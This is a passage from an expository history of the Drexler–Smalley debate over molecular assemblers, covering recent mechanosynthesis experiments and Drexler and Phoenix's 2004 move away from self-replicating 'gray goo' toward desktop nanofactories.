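Smalley began by apologizing for any offense. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, he wrote, had started his own work in nanotechnology. He welcomed what he took to be Drexler's agreement that fingers could not place single atoms, and said that they would do no better with molecules, which contain more atoms to control. He then picked up Drexler's remark about enzymes and ribosomes. If an assembler used tools like these, Smalley agreed that it could do precise chemistry, but this left Drexler with a dilemma:

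- If the tools are real enzymes, they need water. The machine then cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and Smalley pointed out that living things do not make crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminum or titanium.
- If the tools work without water, they require an enzyme-like chemistry that Smalley said "has eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe it.

Smalley also wanted to know where the machine would get its enzymes, and how it would notice and replace a damaged one.

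This is a much better argument than the one about fingers, because it concerns which reactions the machine would use. Smalley overstated the first half, since some enzymes work in other liquids, as Kurzweil pointed out in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. The first half also does little for Smalley's wider purpose, because at most he had ruled out a machine tougher than living things. A self-replicator that needs water could not build a radio, but bacteria need water too, and some of them are dangerous.

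Drexler chose the second option. He described a nanofactory, a desktop system with no enzymes, no living cells and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Computers would control it, conveyors would move the parts, and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. The smallest devices would carry out mechanosynthesis, in which a machine brings the reactants together instead of relying on random motion in a liquid.

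Drexler argued that the positioning would do much of what an enzyme does. A device can hold two molecules at the best angle while their natural vibrations make them collide more than a trillion times per second. It can also keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemical groups attached near the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. He calculated that, for well-chosen reactants, a device could perform about a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

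An illustration printed with the letters shows how a tool might release its load. The tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece, forming new bonds. It then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds between the tool and the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. A sticky finger does not prevent the transfer if the machine can make the finger's bond to the load break first.

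Drexler added that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers should change the position, the reactants or the neighboring groups, or try to make something different. Smalley replied in his last letter that a robot arm pushing molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and the arm controls only a few. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work. Anything better, he argued, would require a tool much like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid to work in.

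Smalley had now changed his claim from a law of nature that forbids all the reactions to a short list of reactions, which chemists can investigate one at a time. Still, he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as silent agreement that the idea could not work. But Drexler had referred him to a strategy several hundred pages long, though nobody had tested it.

Smalley ends the letter by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. He had read thirty of their essays on nanotechnology. Almost half of the writers believed that people could build nanobots that copy themselves, and most feared what would happen as the machines spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help him reassure them. Smalley and Drexler had no further exchange on the subject before Smalley died in 2005.

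Chris Phoenix, who was about to write a paper with Drexler, reviewed the letters for his own organization. The organization concluded that Smalley had failed to show why Drexler's scheme could not work, according to the Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*. That verdict is fair, but Drexler had not shown that his scheme would work either. Kurzweil, who took Drexler's side, admitted that nobody had fully specified an assembler. *Nanosystems* gives a manipulator arm about four million atoms without specifying where each one goes. Freitas and Merkle rightly argue that a proof of impossibility has to exclude every design, whereas one feasible design would prove feasibility, but nobody had produced one.

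### The 2006 review and the first moved atoms

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters. The US National Research Council provided one in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, its report on the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The committee found that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed, error rate or efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems would achieve. It did not call such systems impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. These findings conflicted with both Smalley's claim that assemblers could never work and Drexler's confidence that they could perform a million nearly perfect steps per second.

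In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunneling microscope to arrange xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon clings only weakly to a surface, so they did not have to break or form strong chemical bonds. In 2003, a few months before Smalley and Drexler's exchange in Chemical & Engineering News, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used a microscope tip to remove a chosen atom from silicon and to put an atom into a gap, using only mechanical force and no voltage. Neither Smalley nor Drexler mentioned this result, although it was the best available evidence on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection.

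Other researchers learned to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon with electrons from the tip and then let a gas react at the bare spots. They have made transistors from single atoms this way, but the gas molecules arrive at random angles. According to an undated project summary from the US Department of Energy, scientists could use scanning probes to assemble atomically precise structures "only in 2D". The tip was another difficulty, because researchers seldom knew how the atoms at its end were arranged.

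### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa released three papers that bear directly on the dispute. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors. The company hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and keeps much of its data private, so other laboratories would have to repeat the experiments to check them fully.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, dealt with the tip's unknown structure by reversing the usual arrangement. They scattered tall molecules over a silicon surface and used a flat-ended silicon chip as the probe. Each upright molecule then serves as a sharp tip of known structure, and the researchers build on the chip. The molecule has three legs that grip the surface, a rigid cage and a head of two carbon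 atoms capped with iodine.

To use the molecule as a tool, the researchers knock off the iodine with a voltage, which exposes a highly reactive carbon atom. They line it up with one hydrogen atom on the chip, turn the voltage down to zero and bring the two together. If nothing happens, they try again 50 trillionths of a meter closer. An energy barrier keeps the hydrogen where it is until the carbon is close enough, when the barrier disappears and the hydrogen moves to the carbon. The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

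Construction requires adding atoms as well as removing them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) describes using the same kind of tool to add carbon. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, then pressed the tool's carbon pair against it and pulled back, leaving the pair on the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and in other experiments they added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The yields for the more crowded structures ranged from 84 to 97 percent.

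These results contradict the strong form of the sticky fingers argument. Calculations put the carbon's bond to the tool at almost the same strength as its new bond to the chip, so the carbon could easily have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always came off. The researchers did this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with one tool and no enzyme or liquid.

Results on bare silicon gave more support to Smalley's warning about unwanted reactions. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same tool against a chip without the protective layer of hydrogen. The tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team could rarely make more than about five moves in a row toward a chosen structure.

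Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom that joined its head to its cage with carbon, which makes a stronger bond, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler had proposed in 2003 that reactants be changed in this way when they give the wrong product. He had also suggested changing the neighboring groups, as Cowie and colleagues did with the hydrogen layer in their experiments.

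Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary, describes the debate's central question as whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions, particularly outside water. Drexler was right on that question, at least for a few reactions. The list is still short, as the three papers cover only the removal of hydrogen and silicon and the addition of carbon pairs to silicon or other carbon.

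An assembler would also need far greater reliability. At 93 percent per step, the chance of placing nine pairs without a mistake is about one in two, and the chance of completing a hundred steps without one is less than one in a thousand. Even 163 successes out of 163 are consistent with a failure rate of about 2 percent. Drexler's smallest estimate for a complete self-replicator was nearly 150 million atoms. A machine would need an error rate of no more than about one in 200 million steps to have an even chance of placing that many atoms one by one without a mistake. Drexler planned for spare parts and some tolerance of failure, which would relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues also removed a stray silicon atom that one of their steps had left behind, but correcting mistakes takes reliable steps too.

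The rest of the assembler is missing too. Chemists make the tool molecules by ordinary chemistry, and each molecule performs one transfer before the researchers move to a fresh one. A laboratory microscope does the positioning. The X contains 18 carbon atoms. Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to build a tool, an arm or a conveyor.

If reliable mechanosynthesis counts as the breakthrough that Joy expected by 2020, his prediction was about five years too early. He also expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for it, but the money came from the Canadian government and a banknote printer.

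Freitas and Merkle were more optimistic than Joy about the assembler itself. In 2004 they noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated artificial replicator, a set of blocks from 1957, and the first automatic one, built from Lego in 2002. Researchers had assembled a living amoeba by hand from parts of other amoebas in the early 1970s. Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to that date and suggested that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. A single interval between two toy-like machines was a weak basis for a forecast. By 2026 Freitas and Merkle had co-authored papers on placing carbon atoms two at a time.

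## Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 retreat from gray goo

In December 2003 Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing, his term for making products with molecular machines, needed no swarms of self-replicating nanobots. He made the full case six months later in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a four-page opinion paper in the journal Nanotechnology. His co-author was Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Some of the press read the paper as a retraction, and the BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'".

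### The public alarm of 2002 to 2004

By then the fear had spread far beyond Joy's readers. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny, evolving robots infect people. Phillips (2003) asked in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* whether scare stories would stifle nanotechnology early in its development. That year Prince Charles called on the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to look into the technology's "enormous environmental and social risks". A member of the society's working group recalled in Physics World that the prince's remarks led to banner headlines about robots turning the planet into gray goo.

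The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their joint report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on July 29, 2004, seven weeks after Phoenix and Drexler's paper. The academies judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators. They were more worried about nanoparticles and asked for research into their effects on health and the environment.

A regulator can reasonably put off a question because the technology is still far off, but that doesn't settle what will happen when it arrives. Phoenix and Drexler addressed this by asking why anyone would build a self-replicator at all.

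### From a blacksmith's tools to a nanofactory

Phoenix and Drexler distinguish self-replicators, such as bacteria, which copy themselves without substantial outside help, from what they call autoproductive systems, which people can use to make a duplicate of the system, but only with such help. A blacksmith's tools are their example of an autoproductive system. A blacksmith can use a hammer, an anvil and tongs to make another set, but has to bring the iron, decide what to make and wield the tools.

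Molecular manufacturing depends on some kind of copying. A single assembler would be uselessly slow, as Smalley had pointed out, so a manufacturer would need enormous numbers of machines, and the cheapest way to get them is to have machines make more machines. In 1986 Drexler had expected each assembler to copy itself. In the 2004 paper the number of machines still doubles repeatedly, hence the word "exponential" in the title, but the instructions come from outside the machines.

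This approach leads to the nanofactory, the desktop system Drexler had described to Smalley. Phoenix had published a design for one in 2003. Its smallest machines, about 200 nanometers across, each build a block about their own size from chemicals dissolved in a cooling fluid. Robot arms join eight blocks into one twice as wide, then join eight of those, and after 19 rounds the block is 10.5 centimeters across. According to Freitas and Merkle, Phoenix estimated that a tabletop version might weigh 10 kilograms or less, make 4 kilograms of product in three hours and copy itself in as little as twelve.

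At that rate, one factory could become about a thousand in five days, and together they could make more than 30 tons of goods a day. The number of factories would grow only as long as people installed each new one and supplied it with power and chemicals.

### What a nanofactory leaves out

A runaway replicator would need at least three things that a nanofactory lacks:

- **Chemistry that can digest natural materials.** A nanofactory runs on purified chemicals, but materials in nature are mixed and varied. In its summary of the paper, the University of Toronto Magazine gives the example of a dandelion and a lion, which differ greatly in their chemistry.
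- **A stored description of itself.** The arms in a nanofactory carry no plans and take their orders from a computer, much as in Merkle's broadcast architecture.
- **Mobility.** The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, put this vividly in its press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer, and an arm pulled out of it would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

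Leaving these out also makes the factory cheaper and faster. Merkle explained why at the 1989 Foresight conference, where Joy also spoke. Bacteria need elaborate sets of enzymes to make all twenty amino acids, because their surroundings may not supply them. In a factory that receives ready-made parts, such equipment would only waste time and energy. Drexler later compared a foraging replicator to a car that looks for its own fuel in the forest. Such a car would be harder to design than an ordinary one, cost more and break down more often.

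This is a convincing account of what a manufacturer would want. But Merkle also said that for bacteria in a hostile world, the ability to adapt is worth almost any sacrifice, and the same would be true of a machine that somebody wanted to survive outdoors. Efficiency makes it unlikely that engineers would create gray goo while trying to build something else, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to create it.

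### What they gave up and what they kept

Phoenix and Drexler gave up small self-replicating assemblers as a means of production. They also thought that engineers could develop the first nanofactories without them, because the early machines would be tools that could not operate by themselves. They concluded that "all risk of accidental runaway replication can be avoided" (quoted in Lewis 2009). Avoiding the risk depends on manufacturers choosing the safe design.

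Drexler and Phoenix still considered gray goo possible. In their paper's abstract, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), they write that people could build such machines "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling them. They considered non-replicating weapons a greater danger because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Phoenix warned that factories could make such weapons in unprecedented quantity, leading to an arms race or a war.

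The proposed ban is easier to enforce than Joy's relinquishment in one respect. Joy had admitted that inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden nanotechnology from legitimate commercial work. If no honest manufacturer has a use for a machine that can feed and copy itself outdoors, an inspector who finds one knows that something is wrong. Inspectors have no such simple test for the weapons that Phoenix and Drexler feared more, because a factory that makes them could also make ordinary goods such as bicycles.

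Some reporters left out these distinctions. Drexler complained that the Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, warning of powerful new weapons.

### How much of this was new

Nearly all of the argument predated 2004. *Nanosystems*, published in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay, already contains a factory with its machines fixed in place. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a ten-stage system that would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram object in about an hour.

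Drexler had reached these conclusions about safety even earlier, in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. In the chapter "Safety, Accidents, and Abuse", they write that molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines, that a little care can completely prevent runaway accidents, and that "the chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse". Joy mentions this book in his Wired essay, but his account of the danger comes from Drexler's older book, *Engines of Creation*.

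The larger change came between 1986 and 1991. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler was confident that engineers could prevent accidents, but he expected them to build self-replicators and then restrain them, for instance with a counter that stopped the copying. Five years later, he and his co-authors wrote that building an omnivorous replicator and relying on a clock to shut it off would be like wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch. He still thought accidents were preventable, but he now thought the best way to prevent them was not to build the dangerous machine.

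Drexler's allies took longer to give up self-replicators, which the Foresight Guidelines still allowed for in manufacturing until 2004. Joy is therefore not solely to blame for missing a change that the Foresight Institute had not fully made.

### "I wish I had never used the term"

Drexler's best-known comment on the subject is "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'." Jim Giles quoted it in a news story about the paper for Nature in June 2004. People often repeat it as though Drexler regretted the warning itself.

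That month, Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education, that leaving the risks out of his book would have been irresponsible. In 1986 he had feared that the public might become so enamored of the benefits that it ignored the dangers. Joy's first reading of the book suggests that Drexler was right to worry.

Drexler regretted the name "gray goo", which he found too "appealingly alliterative". He thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention, though that name excludes accidents by definition. He also wished he had started sooner to describe molecular manufacturing as the work of desktop factories. People might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm of bugs. By his own account, the field had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more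 than ten years before he wrote the article.

### Objections to the retreat

Over dinner in 2005, Ray Kurzweil told Brad Templeton of the Foresight Institute that he suspected the change was largely political. Templeton reported the conversation in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*. Kurzweil also thought people would still need self-replicators to defend against hostile ones. Templeton understood the suspicion, because self-replicators are frightening and the political case for dropping them was compelling, but he thought there were solid engineering reasons too.

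Templeton gives an example in which people urgently need machines to fight a new germ. Each machine's working parts take half an hour to build, and the equipment that lets it copy itself takes another half hour. A single self-replicating machine would need 30 doublings, or 30 hours, to become a billion. A permanent factory with a billion constructors would make its first billion machines in half an hour.

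The comparison is unfair because the factory starts with a billion constructors and the self-replicators start with one machine. If the defenders kept a billion self-replicators in storage, these would roughly match the factory for two hours and then pull ahead. Templeton admits that self-replicators would eventually overtake a factory of fixed size, so he lets the factory grow too. Its constructors could double faster than self-replicators because they share one computer and one set of plans. This engineering argument is the better half of his answer, and it doesn't depend on fear of gray goo.

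Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, accepts that large factories would apparently prevent an accidental release, but objects that a determined adversary could get around the safeguards. Under the broadcast architecture, for instance, an attacker could redesign the machines to keep their copying instructions and pass them on, adding memory if they had too little. He notes that encryption had done little to stop people from copying music.

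These examples all start with a machine that can copy itself but has a lock to prevent it. A nanofactory would give the attacker much less to start with, because it can't digest plants or move around. The greater worry is that someone would use a nanofactory to build the missing parts. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit foresaw this in 1991. They wrote that if anyone were free to build anything with molecular manufacturing, someone would someday make a dangerous replicator and turn it loose, "if only out of sheer spite". Joy made a very similar argument nine years later. Their remedy was the limited assemblers of Drexler's first book, and something similar is still necessary if factories are safe but people might misuse them. The phrase "little incentive" in the 2004 paper doesn't account for people who would act out of spite.

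Kurzweil wanted two exceptions to the Foresight Institute's rule against replicators that can live in the wild, one for probes exploring other planetary systems and one for defense. Freitas told him that factories placed around the world in advance could make enough non-replicating defenders. Kurzweil thought this would work at first but not against the more varied threats he expected later.

Kurzweil imagines a two-phase attack to show why defenders must respond quickly. The machines first spread for several weeks while using only one in a thousand trillion of the carbon atoms in living things. By Freitas's estimate of the world's biomass, that would be about a kilogram of carbon, far too little for a satellite to detect. The machines then multiply in place and consume everything in about 90 minutes, before defenders from a distant factory could arrive.

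The 90-minute figure does not account for waste heat. By Freitas's formula, even machines that could work at the boiling point of water would need days to convert the biosphere, which is enough time for factories to make and send out defenders. The scenario is more troubling if the attacker only wants to kill people, because that would take far less material and release far less heat.

The Foresight Institute's undated post *Self-replicating machines and risk* questions whether self-replication is the right thing to worry about. It compares a nanofactory that builds its products from acetylene with one that only snaps together ready-made blocks. The block-snapping factory has perhaps a tenth of the functions, so an engineer could fairly easily make it copy itself. The acetylene factory would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to do the same, yet it would be much more useful to a government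 trying to acquire nanotechnology. The comparison fits Phoenix and Drexler's argument about accidents, since a machine that copies itself is harmless if it stops when the blocks run out. It is less reassuring about deliberate abuse, because a ban on dangerous self-replicators would not cover the more useful factory.

### Drexler's later views

Drexler became more dismissive of gray goo after the paper. In *No gooey nonsense*, a comment on a journal article, Drexler (2008) calls the scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book. He adds that even those statements concerned ideas that were obsolete a few years later. His point about obsolescence is fair, but his account of the scenarios' origin is not, because the omnivorous bacteria were his own and in 2004 he had acknowledged sketching a worst case on purpose.

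Drexler renamed his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing" in *Radical Abundance* (2013). The historian Patrick McCray approved of the name in *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), observing that "manufacturing" suggests industry and jobs, though the core idea was still building things atom by atom, with both promise and peril. According to a review published by the Foundation for Economic Education, Drexler also presents Smalley as a main source of the fear of deadly nanobot swarms. Smalley had accused Drexler of the same thing in 2003. Smalley helped publicize the idea by attacking it, but Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Joy's essay both came first.

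In a lecture called *Nanotechnology: The Big Picture*, Drexler ranked arms control far above gray goo "nanobugs" as a concern. By 2009 he had also written that technology would eventually make terrorism easy to suppress, and that the hard part would be keeping governments from using the same power to suppress much else.

In January 2015 Drexler discussed nanofactories with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, which published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). He thought a well-organized effort might build one within ten years but did not expect it to happen, and ten years later nobody had built one. The factories he described depended less on special supplies than the ones he and Phoenix described in 2004. They could take carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the air, and people in places without industry could use a chemical processor to prepare local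 materials for them. One nanofactory could make the parts for another.

This factory would have some of the chemistry that Phoenix and Drexler had counted on leaving out, and its owner could store the plans for a duplicate as a computer file. It would still need a large supply of energy and probably someone to fit the pieces together, and it could not move. In 1991, Drexler and his co-authors had considered a similar factory that ran on sunlight and molecules from the air, and were satisfied that it "isn't going to slip away".
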